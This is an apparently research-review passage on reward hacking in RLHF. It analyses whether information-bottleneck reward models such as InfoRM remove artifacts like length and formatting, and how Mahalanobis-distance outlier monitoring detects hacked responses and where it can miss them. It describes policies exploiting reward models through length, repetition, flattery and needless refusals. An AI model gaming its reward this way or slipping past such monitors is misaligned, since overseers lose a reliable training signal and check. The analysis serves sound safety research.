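Their simulation of repeated training is more relevant to reward hacking. In each of ten rounds, they fitted scores and then increased the probability of high-scoring responses. The embedding error and the total excess loss both grew. This can happen with a fixed embedding. All responses in a group have the same score, so reweighting makes high-scoring groups more common without changing the mix of responses within any group. If the high-scoring groups contain the most important lost distinctions, the average error rises. A compression that loses little on ordinary training responses may therefore lose more on the responses that a policy learns to write.

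### What the practical tests miss

Nobody knows the true win rate for every pair of responses to a real prompt, so researchers test reward models indirectly. The most common test is accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which detects a loss of information that changes rankings. But because these pairs resemble the training pairs, a compression that removes a shortcut could score lower on this test and still be safer to optimize against.

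Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* why this makes it a poor guide to reinforcement learning. A policy tends to shift probability toward responses that are already fairly likely and score above its current average. Misranking two low-scoring responses may therefore have little effect, and some mistakes even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a more likely but mediocre response had 0.8, and all the others had −1. A policy trained on these true rewards got stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. When the experimenters wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

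They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models. A version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a standard benchmark, tests a wider range of skills, with 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, the benchmark also checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.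 This detects some losses that ranking two responses would miss.

Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The score was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised a policy's average on other tasks from 54.1 to around 60. The trained policy scored much lower when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high. A compression method that raises a reward model's RewardBench 2 score by a few points may therefore make no difference to the trained policy.

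Earlier benchmarks had the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also warns that a higher benchmark score does not necessarily lead to a better policy. However, *RM-Bench* (2024) found that its scores tracked best-of-N gains in code and math.

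Benchmarks can also contain artifacts. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for features that predict the label, found that in RewardBench 2's safety items, an apologetic refusal multiplied a response's odds of being the correct one by up to 161. This is partly by design, because each safety item has one response that does not comply and three that do. Markdown headers were predictive in the factuality items, and length was predictive even in the items with several right answers. A reward model could score well by using these patterns, but they don't prove that any model does. The labels are also imperfect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the 450 safety items, including one that rewards refusing to write a *Game of Thrones* script.

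Bias-specific tests measure shortcuts more directly. RM-Bench reports accuracy separately for pairs where length and formatting favor the correct response and pairs where they favor the wrong one. A large gap between the two suggests that the reward model relies on style. *Patterning in Practice* explains that in several categories, the correct answers do not depend on annotators' taste. Code answers are checked with unit tests and math answers against known solutions, while the wrong chat responses contain planted factual errors.

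Such tests cover only the biases that their designers thought of, and reducing one bias may not reduce another. In a comparison of 24 reward models, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that models with higher RewardBench scores showed less stereotyping by race and religion, but not by gender or profession. A reward model can also easily pass a test of bias alone by giving every response the same score. It would then have no preference for length or bold text, but its scores would contain no preference information either.

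Gold reward after optimization most directly measures whether the policy gets better, which is what matters. It also covers the unusual responses that a policy produces during training. But it requires training a policy for each reward model, and the result depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm as well as the reward model.

It also depends on the gold model's preferences. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM, one of the models that favored bold text in the formatting test described earlier. They found similar trends with a different gold model and with a GPT model as judge, so their result depends less on ArmoRM, though GPT-4 Turbo also favored bold text in the formatting test.

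## Why compression does not by itself single out artifacts

The case for compressing a reward model's embedding rests on a short argument:

1. Artifacts are irrelevant to preference.
2. A compressed representation trained on preference labels drops whatever is irrelevant.
3. It therefore drops artifacts.

Miao and colleagues make a version of this argument for InfoRM. They describe spurious features as ones that "correlate with the ranking labels but are irrelevant to actual human preferences", give length as an example, and propose a bottleneck to filter them out.

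The argument uses "irrelevant" in two senses. In the first premise, a property is irrelevant if it gives no reason to prefer a response. In the second, an irrelevant property has to carry no information about the label, because the label is the only evidence of what people prefer in the training objective. A nuisance feature is irrelevant in both senses, but an artifact is irrelevant only in the first, since by definition it predicts the label.

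### Nuisance features

The argument works for nuisance features. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites a proposition by Achille and Soatto that limits how much a sufficient representation can keep about them. Let X be the prompt and responses, Z the representation and N a nuisance feature. Then

I(X; Z) ≥ I(N, Y; Z) = I(N; Z) + I(Y; Z | N) ≥ I(N; Z) + I(Y; Z)

The first step is the data-processing inequality, and the last holds because N carries no information about Y. If Z is sufficient, I(Y; Z) equals I(X; Y), so

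I(N; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(X; Y)

The right side is the information in Z beyond what is needed to predict the label. As compression brings this toward zero, the information in Z about nuisance features must approach zero too.

The proof fails for artifacts at its last step. If Z records only length, then I(Y; Z | length) is zero, although I(Y; Z) is positive. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* also suggests that compression can focus a model on the factors directly and causally related to the label, but the bound does not support this when other factors predict the label too.

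### An example with two cues

Suppose each preference pair has two cues. The length cue picks out the longer response, which people prefer 80% of the time. The quality cue picks out the better response, which they prefer 75% of the time. The cues' errors are independent.

Length alone carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the label, where 0.722 is the entropy of an 80/20 outcome. Quality carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. To find what they carry together, we can split the pairs into two groups:

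- The cues agree in 65% of pairs (60% where both are right and 5% where both are wrong). They are then right 92.3% of the time, which leaves 0.391 bits of uncertainty.
- They conflict in 35% of pairs (20% where length is right and 15% where quality is). Length is then right 57.1% of the time, which leaves 0.985 bits.

The average uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.391 + 0.35 × 0.985 = 0.599 bits, so the two cues together carry 0.401 bits.

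Miao and colleagues' objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where S is the compressed representation and β sets the strength of compression. The second term is the information S keeps about the input that the label does not already supply. For simplicity, suppose the representation can keep both cues, one or neither.

| Representation | Information about label | Information penalized | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if length becomes uninformative |
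|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 0.401 | 1.533 | 80% | 50% |
| Length only | 0.278 | 0.722 | 80% | 50% |
| Quality only | 0.189 | 0.811 | 75% | 75% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Increasing compression removes quality before length. Adding quality to a representation that already keeps length gains 0.123 bits of information about the label but adds a penalty of 0.811β, so it helps only if β is below 0.123/0.811, or about 0.15. Above that, keeping length alone is best until β reaches 0.278/0.722, or about 0.385, beyond which the best representation keeps nothing. Quality alone is never best, because it carries less information about the label than length does and incurs a larger penalty.

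Length incurs the smaller penalty because it predicts the label better. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), which derives an objective with the same penalty, shows that I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y). Each cue takes one bit to store, and the penalty subtracts the information the cue carries about the label, I(S; Y). The penalty for keeping an artifact therefore shrinks as the artifact predicts the label more strongly.

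The last column shows what happens if longer responses stop being preferred, for instance because a policy has learned to make every response long or short regardless of its content. A reward head trained on both cues gives the longer response 1.39 points and the better response 1.10. When the cues conflict, the longer response wins by 0.29 points, so the model ranks every pair by length and its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as with length alone. No value of β selects the quality-only model, even though it would still be right 75% of the time and is only 5 points less accurate than the two-cue model on the training distribution.

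Dropping quality also makes the scores worse. Once length is uninformative, the average loss is 1.07 bits with both cues and 1.32 bits with length alone, compared with 1 bit from giving both responses the same score.

If we swap the percentages, so that quality matches the label 80% of the time and length 75%, compression removes length first by the same calculation, as its proponents hope, because the artifact is now the weaker cue. When length becomes uninformative, the model with both cues keeps its 80% accuracy because it already ranks by quality, but dropping length lowers the loss from 0.86 to 0.72 bits.

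*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) describes a similar order in the compression of biological data. The most compressed representation captures only part of the most relevant feature. Added capacity is first used to describe that feature in more detail, and only later to describe the next most relevant one.

Real encoders can also keep part of a cue or mix cues together. InfoRM's encoder, for example, can keep a cue partially because it adds Gaussian noise to its representation. In the original example, a code could record whether both cues favor the first response, both favor the second, or they conflict. This code beats keeping both cues in full once β exceeds 0.015, and it beats keeping length alone until β reaches 0.25. If length then becomes uninformative and the model breaks ties at random, the model using this code ranks 62.5%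 of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for the uncompressed model. With the percentages swapped, it ranks 65% correctly, compared with 80% for the uncompressed model. So the same compression can help or hurt, depending on which cue was stronger in training.

### When artifacts are weak

The best defense of compression is that real artifacts may resemble the swapped example. In the earlier example, correctness decided 60 of the 100 pairs and length had no effect of its own. A representation that fully captured correctness would gain nothing by adding length, so even slight compression would remove length.

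Compression still works there if the model often misses errors. Suppose the embedding captures the difference in correctness in only half of the 60 pairs. In the 70 pairs where it captures no difference, the longer response wins 40 times, or 57%, so length helps predict the label, but it adds only 0.01 bits of information. The objective drops length once β exceeds 0.011 and keeps the correctness cue until β reaches 0.34. Between these values, compression removes the shortcut and loses almost no information about the label.

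The artifacts researchers have counted are often fairly weak. For example, the 60% length cue in RRM's training data carries only 0.03 bits. But quality is also made up of many properties, some of which may rarely matter. A factual error or a gap in a proof may decide any pair it occurs in but occur in few pairs, while nearly every pair differs in length. A bottleneck could therefore keep length and drop the ability to detect a rare type of error.

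### How easily a network learns each cue

Two cues that take one bit each to store can differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. For example, a network can count words more easily than it can check a proof. Neural networks tend to learn simple features first and sometimes learn nothing else, which is called simplicity bias. If a reward model never learned to detect quality, compressing its embedding cannot add that ability.

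Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme this can be. They built a dataset with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Using the simple feature took one threshold, while using a complex one took six. Networks trained on this dataset reached about 95% accuracy, which fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When they removed the simple feature before training, networks of the same size learned the complex features and reached 100%. Averaging several networks or training them on adversarial examples did not solve the problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

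In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave networks a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. Deep networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. A linear reward head therefore offers little protection against this bias, because training also shapes the nonlinear network beneath it.

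Predictivity and availability can also reinforce each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased.

Simplicity can also protect against artifacts that are hard to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

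description length = bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels given the rule

This compresses the rule instead of the embedding. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data, so the best rule depends on the size of the dataset. To illustrate, consider three rules:

| Rule | Bits to describe | Extra bits per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artifact | 100 | 0.11 |
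| Quality | 600 | 0.01 |
| Quality and a complex artifact | 1,600 | 0 |

The quality rule needs 500 more bits than the simple artifact but saves 0.10 bits per pair, so it becomes the better choice after 5,000 pairs. The last rule needs 1,000 more bits than the quality rule and saves only another 0.01 bits per pair, so it becomes the better choice only after 100,000 pairs. Between 5,000 and 100,000 pairs, the pressure for simplicity favors the quality rule.

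Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. The digit's color was a simple spurious cue, and patterns along the edge of the image were a complex one. As the dataset grew, networks switched cues at about the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points. These images had clearly separate features, and the researchers acknowledge that real tasks often involve several partly predictive ones.

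Artifacts probably differ in which side of this trade-off they fall on. Length and bold text are easy to detect, so a preference for simple features favors them. Agreement with a user's mistaken claim is harder to detect, because the model has to compare the response with the prompt. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which have learned much about what text means. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex but reliable features easier to learn. Pretraining may not be enough, since Hermann and colleagues found that availability still affected image models after it.

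### Chance correlations

When data is limited, compression helps by dropping features that predict the label only by luck. With 600 preference pairs, the best of 4,096 independent yes-or-no features unrelated to the label would match it about 57% of the time, so it would look almost as useful as a length cue that matches the label 60% of the time.

With 600,000 pairs, the feature that best matches the label by chance would match it only about 50.2% of the time, while a cue with a real 60% match rate would still match it 60% of the time. More data therefore shrinks accidental correlations, but artifacts stay as predictive as before. Compression can improve accuracy on held-out pairs by removing the accidental correlations while leaving the artifacts in place.

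Compression can even increase reliance on artifacts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ridge regression, which limits overfitting by penalizing large weights. They proved that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. A developer who chose the penalty by its loss on data like the training data would therefore get a model that relies more on the spurious feature than one trained with a slightly weaker penalty. Penalizing weights is different from compressing an embedding, but choosing β by accuracy on held-out pairs carries the same risk.

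Other work links compressibility with robustness. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes both to large learning rates. If so, a network that is easy to compress may be robust because of the learning rate used to train it, rather than because of compression.

### Compression with several environments

The most developed theory in favor of compression combines it with data from several environments, which are groups of data where the spurious cue predicts the label to different degrees. For example, people might choose the longer response 80% of the time in one set of preference pairs and 65% in another. The best weight on length alone is then 1.39 in the first set and 0.62 in the second. If the quality cue is right 75% of the time in both sets, its best weight is 1.10 in both. An invariance constraint requires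 the same head to be optimal in every environment, which rules out the length-only representation.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call features invariant if their relation to the label is the same in every environment. They show that whether a bottleneck needs this help depends on whether the invariant features contain all the input's information about the label.

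When they do, a bottleneck can be enough by itself. In a simple example, the invariant feature determines the label exactly, and a spurious feature usually agrees with it. Keeping the invariant feature takes one bit and allows no errors. Keeping only the spurious feature also takes one bit but leads to errors, and keeping both takes more than one bit. Compression therefore selects the invariant feature, as it did when correctness fully accounted for length.

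When the invariant features contain only part of the information about the label, the bottleneck can select the wrong cue. Suppose a response is good if its level of detail matches the difficulty of the question. Neither detail nor difficulty alone predicts the label, but whether they match predicts it 75% of the time. If a spurious cue predicts the label 80% of the time in the training data, it is more accurate there and takes one bit to keep instead of two. An encoder that first computed whether detail and difficulty match would also need only one bit, but the spurious cue would still be more accurate, so the invariance constraint has to exclude it.

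Ahuja and colleagues tested four training methods on small synthetic problems. The table gives their average classification errors for one problem of each type.

| Invariant features contain | Environments | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All label information | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| All label information | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Part of it | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
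| Part of it | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

The bottleneck nearly eliminated errors in the first problem. In the second, no method did better than chance with three environments, and the methods with an invariance constraint did best with six. The results in the last row varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18 to 20 points. In theory, combining the two methods should work in both types of problem, but it failed in the second row. The combination may be hard to train.

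The guarantees also have demanding conditions. For linear regression with partly informative features, there must be more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, so an embedding with 4,096 coordinates would need more than 8,192. For linear classification, if training contains no borderline cases, no method can guarantee success unless the invariant features stay within the range seen in training, and optimizing a policy may well push them outside it. Even when these conditions hold, the invariance constraint can remove only artifacts whose strength varies across environments. If people preferred longer responses equally often in every dataset, length would count as invariant.

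A more recent result shows that the form of the invariance constraint matters. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective that spreads representations out overall while compressing those within each class. It compares a feature that always matches the label with one that disagrees with it a fraction δ of the time. At one setting of the paper's formula, with δ at 1%, the second feature scores within about 5% of the best possible. If that feature's relation to the label then reverses, a classifier trained on it is wrong 99% of the time. The paper also adds a requirement that the same way of coding the classes be optimal in every training environment. The unreliable feature still satisfies it, because the requirement constrains how the representation arranges the classes but not how reliably the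 feature predicts the label.

They also trained an image model with this objective to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using photos in which 95% of each type appeared against the matching background. The model correctly classified 46.8% of test photos with the opposite backgrounds, and only 10.9% of those showing waterbirds on land.

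## Reward models with an information bottleneck

InfoRM puts a small, noisy layer between a reward model's embedding and its score. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM showed fewer signs of reward hacking and won more comparisons than those trained with ordinary reward models. But a policy can improve for reasons other than the removal of artifacts, and Miao and colleagues present much less evidence about artifacts than about policies.

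### From embedding to score

InfoRM scores a response in four steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding h, as in an ordinary reward model.
2. A linear layer, the encoder, turns h into 128 means μ and 128 standard deviations σ.
3. For each of the 128 coordinates, the model draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes s = μ + σε.
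4. A reward head turns the 128 values of s into a score. This head is a small neural network instead of a single linear layer.

In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 4,096 coordinates therefore become 128. The training loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log p + β(KL₁ + KL₂)

where p is the probability the model gives to the person's choice, as before. KL₁ and KL₂ are penalties for the two responses. Each is the KL divergence between the distribution of s for that response and a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

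½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information about the response. To record length, the encoder has to move the distributions for long and short responses apart, for example with μ = 0.9 for long responses, μ = −0.9 for short ones and σ = 0.44 for both. The head can then identify the longer of two responses more than 99% of the time. The penalty is 0.82 per response, so at β = 0.1, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, the two penalties add 0.16 to the loss on each pair. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, knowing which one is longer lowers the loss by only 0.02. A noisier code has a smaller penalty but carries less information, and once β exceeds 0.04, no code for this cue alone lowers the loss by more than its penalty adds. At β = 0.1, a cue of this kind would have to match the label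 about 66% of the time before encoding it alone reduced the total loss.

Length can still affect the score because one coordinate can encode a mixture of properties. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0.8 for better responses and −0.8 for worse ones, with σ = 0.6. The better response wins 75% of the time, the longer one wins 60%, and length is unrelated to quality. Raising the mean by 0.1 for long responses and lowering it by 0.1 for short ones adds only 0.001 to the loss at β = 0.1, because the penalty grows with the square of the shift. The shift also reduces the first term of the loss by about 0.003, so it lowers the total loss. A bottleneck can therefore remove length as a separate feature but keep it as a small part of the score.

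### The stated objective and the trained one

The objective described earlier, I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y), is impractical to compute for text, so Miao and colleagues replace each term with something they can estimate and train on the resulting lower bound.

They first replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is larger by I(S; Y) and so also penalizes information about the label. This changes little, because

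I(S; Y) − β I(X; S) = (1 − β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Training with β = 0.1 is therefore equivalent to using the stated objective with β = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

The average KL penalty then replaces I(X; S). It exceeds I(X; S) by an amount that depends on how far the distribution of codes over all pairs is from a standard normal. For example, if the code records the topic, the loss penalizes this in both responses, although topic alone cannot help rank two responses to the same prompt. The label loss replaces I(S; Y), using the bound introduced earlier. Lowering the training loss therefore raises a lower bound on the stated objective.

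Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that limits how much worse a model's average loss can be on new data than on its training data. The limit is tighter when I(X; S) is smaller. But the theorem assumes that the new data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it applies to overfitting and not to artifacts.

Developers choose both β and the number of coordinates. Miao and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 coordinates. The number of coordinates limits how much information the code can hold, but a model with more coordinates doesn't necessarily keep more information, since it can leave the unneeded ones as pure noise.

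### Results with a gold reward

For the simulation, Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2, as the gold model on 20,000 preference pairs. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained proxies of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They used reinforcement learning to train the Pythia policy against each proxy and plotted the gold score.

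With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell late in training. The flipped labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels.

The baselines were the starting policy, an ordinary proxy with and without a KL penalty, and an ensemble, which averages several reward models' scores and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. With the ordinary proxy, raising the KL coefficient improved the policy's final gold score up to 0.001 and lowered it beyond that. InfoRM did better than the ordinary proxy at every KL setting tested, and switching to InfoRM helped more than using a larger ordinary proxy. When the policy trained on prompts from Flan, a dataset unlike the one used for the preference pairs, its gold score stayed fairly stable with InfoRM but dropped sharply with the ordinary proxy.

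These results show less reward hacking, but not what the bottleneck removed. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves every cue's advantage over guessing, so a length cue that matched 60% of labels would match 55%, and a quality cue that matched 75% would match 62.5%. InfoRM's stability with flipped labels is therefore evidence that it resists random error, but not that it resists a consistent preference for something irrelevant. The experimenters did not plant an artifact in the data, and the simulation cannot detect an artifact that the gold model also rewards.

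### Results with human preferences

Miao and colleagues next trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using Vicuna-7B as both the base of the reward model and the starting policy. They ran a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost, and the rest were ties. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

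| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, though only narrowly against WARM on AlpacaFarm, a set of general prompts outside the training data. Adding a bottleneck to the ensemble also helped. On helpfulness prompts, the combination won 48.7% of comparisons with the ensemble alone and lost 15.6%.

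These results are about policies and cannot show whether InfoRM rewards formatting or length less, because the judge may reward them too. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged responses to at least the AlpacaFarm prompts, strongly favored bold text in the formatting test described earlier.

Accuracy tests evaluate the reward model directly. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model were almost equally accurate (73.7% versus 73.6% for helpfulness, and 72.7% versus 72.3% for harmlessness). This result is consistent with InfoRM removing either a weak artifact or nothing. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 40.6%.

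Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with three more base models. The gains on TruthfulQA were smaller with these models, between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Across all four base models, InfoRM raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 3.8 points and on RM-Bench by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

RM-Bench could have tested artifact removal fairly directly. If InfoRM relies less on style, its accuracy should rise mainly on pairs where style favors the wrong response. Miao and colleagues report only the overall score, which could also rise because the model judges content better.

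### Shorter responses

Length is the artifact with the most direct evidence. Miao and colleagues measured the average length of responses at successive stages of reinforcement learning, using prompts from 12 datasets. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against the ordinary reward model. The researchers take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length.

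Response length is relevant because a policy trained with a reward model that overvalues length should write longer responses. But reward hacking also often lengthens responses by making them repetitive. A reward model that scores repetition lower would therefore shorten responses even if its preference for length among sensible answers stayed the same.

In the 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues added a penalty, described below, that applies only while the policy is training. Responses became even shorter, although the reward model and what it had learned about length did not change.

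A stronger test would change a response's length without changing its content, as the rewriting method described earlier tries to do, and compare how much the score changes under InfoRM and under an ordinary reward model. Training one probe to predict length from h and another to predict it from s would show whether the code still contains information about length. Miao and colleagues ran neither test. For other artifacts, they offer only sample responses in which the InfoRM policy answers harmless questions that other policies refuse. These examples suggest that the policy is less overcautious, but they are again evidence only about the policy.

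The tests of different β values have the same limitation. In the 2024 experiments, the policy's win rate on harmlessness prompts was highest with 128 coordinates and β = 0.1. If this setting worked best because it removed artifacts, the score should become less sensitive to length as β rises toward 0.1, and higher values should start to remove useful information. Win rates cannot distinguish this explanation from reduced overfitting, which would also make an intermediate β work best.

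InfoRM's objective has no term for length or any other particular artifact. *DIR*, the bottleneck-inspired method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, instead targets identified biases such as response length.

### Reward hacking as an outlier

InfoRM can also be used to look for reward hacking while a policy is training. In 2024, Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses tended to have codes far from those of the starting model's responses. They first measured this with an index that clusters the trained policy's responses and sums the clusters' distances from the starting model's nearest responses, giving larger clusters more weight.

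In 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced this index with the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a code s is from the average code m of the starting model's responses, relative to how much those responses usually vary:

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a code one unit from the average along the first has a distance of 1, while a code one unit from the average along the second has a distance of 10.

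The outliers were checked against labels from GPT-4, which marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. Across four base models and 15 datasets, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses. Straight-line distance did not separate the two groups well in a comparison on one model and dataset. Hacked responses must therefore differ mainly in directions along which the starting model's responses vary little.

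They use the distance in two ways. The first is a penalty during reinforcement learning, which they call information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL). The policy maximizes the average of

score − γD

where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and 0.1 worked best. A KL penalty discourages the policy from changing the probabilities of particular words. IBL allows such changes as long as the resulting response has a code in the usual range.

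The second use is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), the share of a policy's responses that are statistical outliers. If the starting model's codes follow a bell-shaped distribution with 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 about 1% of the time. Responses beyond that cutoff count as outliers, so MOP should be about 1% before training and rise as the policy moves away from the starting model. The actual rate of false alarms may differ, because Miao and colleagues apply another mapping to the codes and discard the starting model's extreme responses before setting the range.

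When policies were trained against ordinary reward models, MOP rose sharply late in training, but it stayed low with InfoRM. It also rose late in training when β was below 0.1. For a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, stopping training when MOP jumped worked better than a KL penalty, so InfoRM can monitor hacking of a reward model that has no bottleneck.

The penalty mattered most for safety. These experiments used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, which Miao and colleagues consider a harder test than using twice as many helpfulness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone won 62–71% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The table shows the percentages won and lost against the same model on harmlessness prompts.

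| Base model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with IBL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without IBL lost to an ordinary KL penalty more often than it won with two of the four base models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts. Combining InfoRM with IBL worked better than either the KL penalty or InfoRM alone.

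### Outliers do not require artifact removal

Miao and colleagues attribute the outliers to the bottleneck keeping preference information and discarding the rest, which would make a hacked response stand out because it lacks what people want. But hacked responses can also stand out because the compressed representation records the artifact they exploit.

Suppose one of the 128 coordinates tracks length, and the starting model's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. If a policy learns to write 600 words, its responses are 8 standard deviations from the average on that coordinate, which adds 64 to D². An otherwise typical response would then have a D² of about 191, well above the cutoff of 168. If the bottleneck had removed all information about length, the extra words would not change the code, and MOP could not detect a response whose only fault was its length. MOP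 can therefore detect the exploitation of an artifact only if the code retains some information about the artifact or about something that changes with it.

In two-dimensional plots of an ordinary reward model's embeddings, outliers were more scattered than in InfoRM's and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The difference may arise because InfoRM discards irrelevant features. But its KL term also pulls all the codes toward one standard normal distribution, which would make outliers easier to recognize whichever features remain. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance in an ordinary embedding, reduced to 128 coordinates by some other method, would help separate these explanations.

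Some of the evidence is also circular. IBL penalizes the same distance that MOP measures, so a low MOP with IBL shows that the penalty worked, but not that responses improved. Miao and colleagues also judged several competing reward models by how many outliers their policies produced in InfoRM's own latent space. The GPT-4 labels are a more independent check, but they cover only repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance, so they could miss a policy that flatters users or puts every answer in bold.

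Miao and colleagues show that IBL matches a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Their theoretical argument does not assume that artifacts are gone either. It starts with a linear reward head on fixed features s, so the score is w·s. The preference data leave some uncertainty about the weights w. A response with unusual features could receive very different scores under different plausible weights, so its lowest plausible score is far below its estimated one. The gap between these two scores is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance.

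The proof works for any features that average zero, including artifacts. It depends on assumptions that the experiments do not fully meet. It assumes a linear head, but InfoRM's is nonlinear. It treats the two responses in a pair as independent, although they share a prompt. It also assumes that the preference data come from the starting model, while the main experiments used Anthropic's existing dataset. IBL is still a reasonable safeguard against responses unlike the training data, but it does little to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's moderate preference for length or bold text while staying within the usual range.

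### Features before and after the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla directly examined what a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data with different values of β, then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Comparing the two sets of features shows which ones survive the bottleneck.

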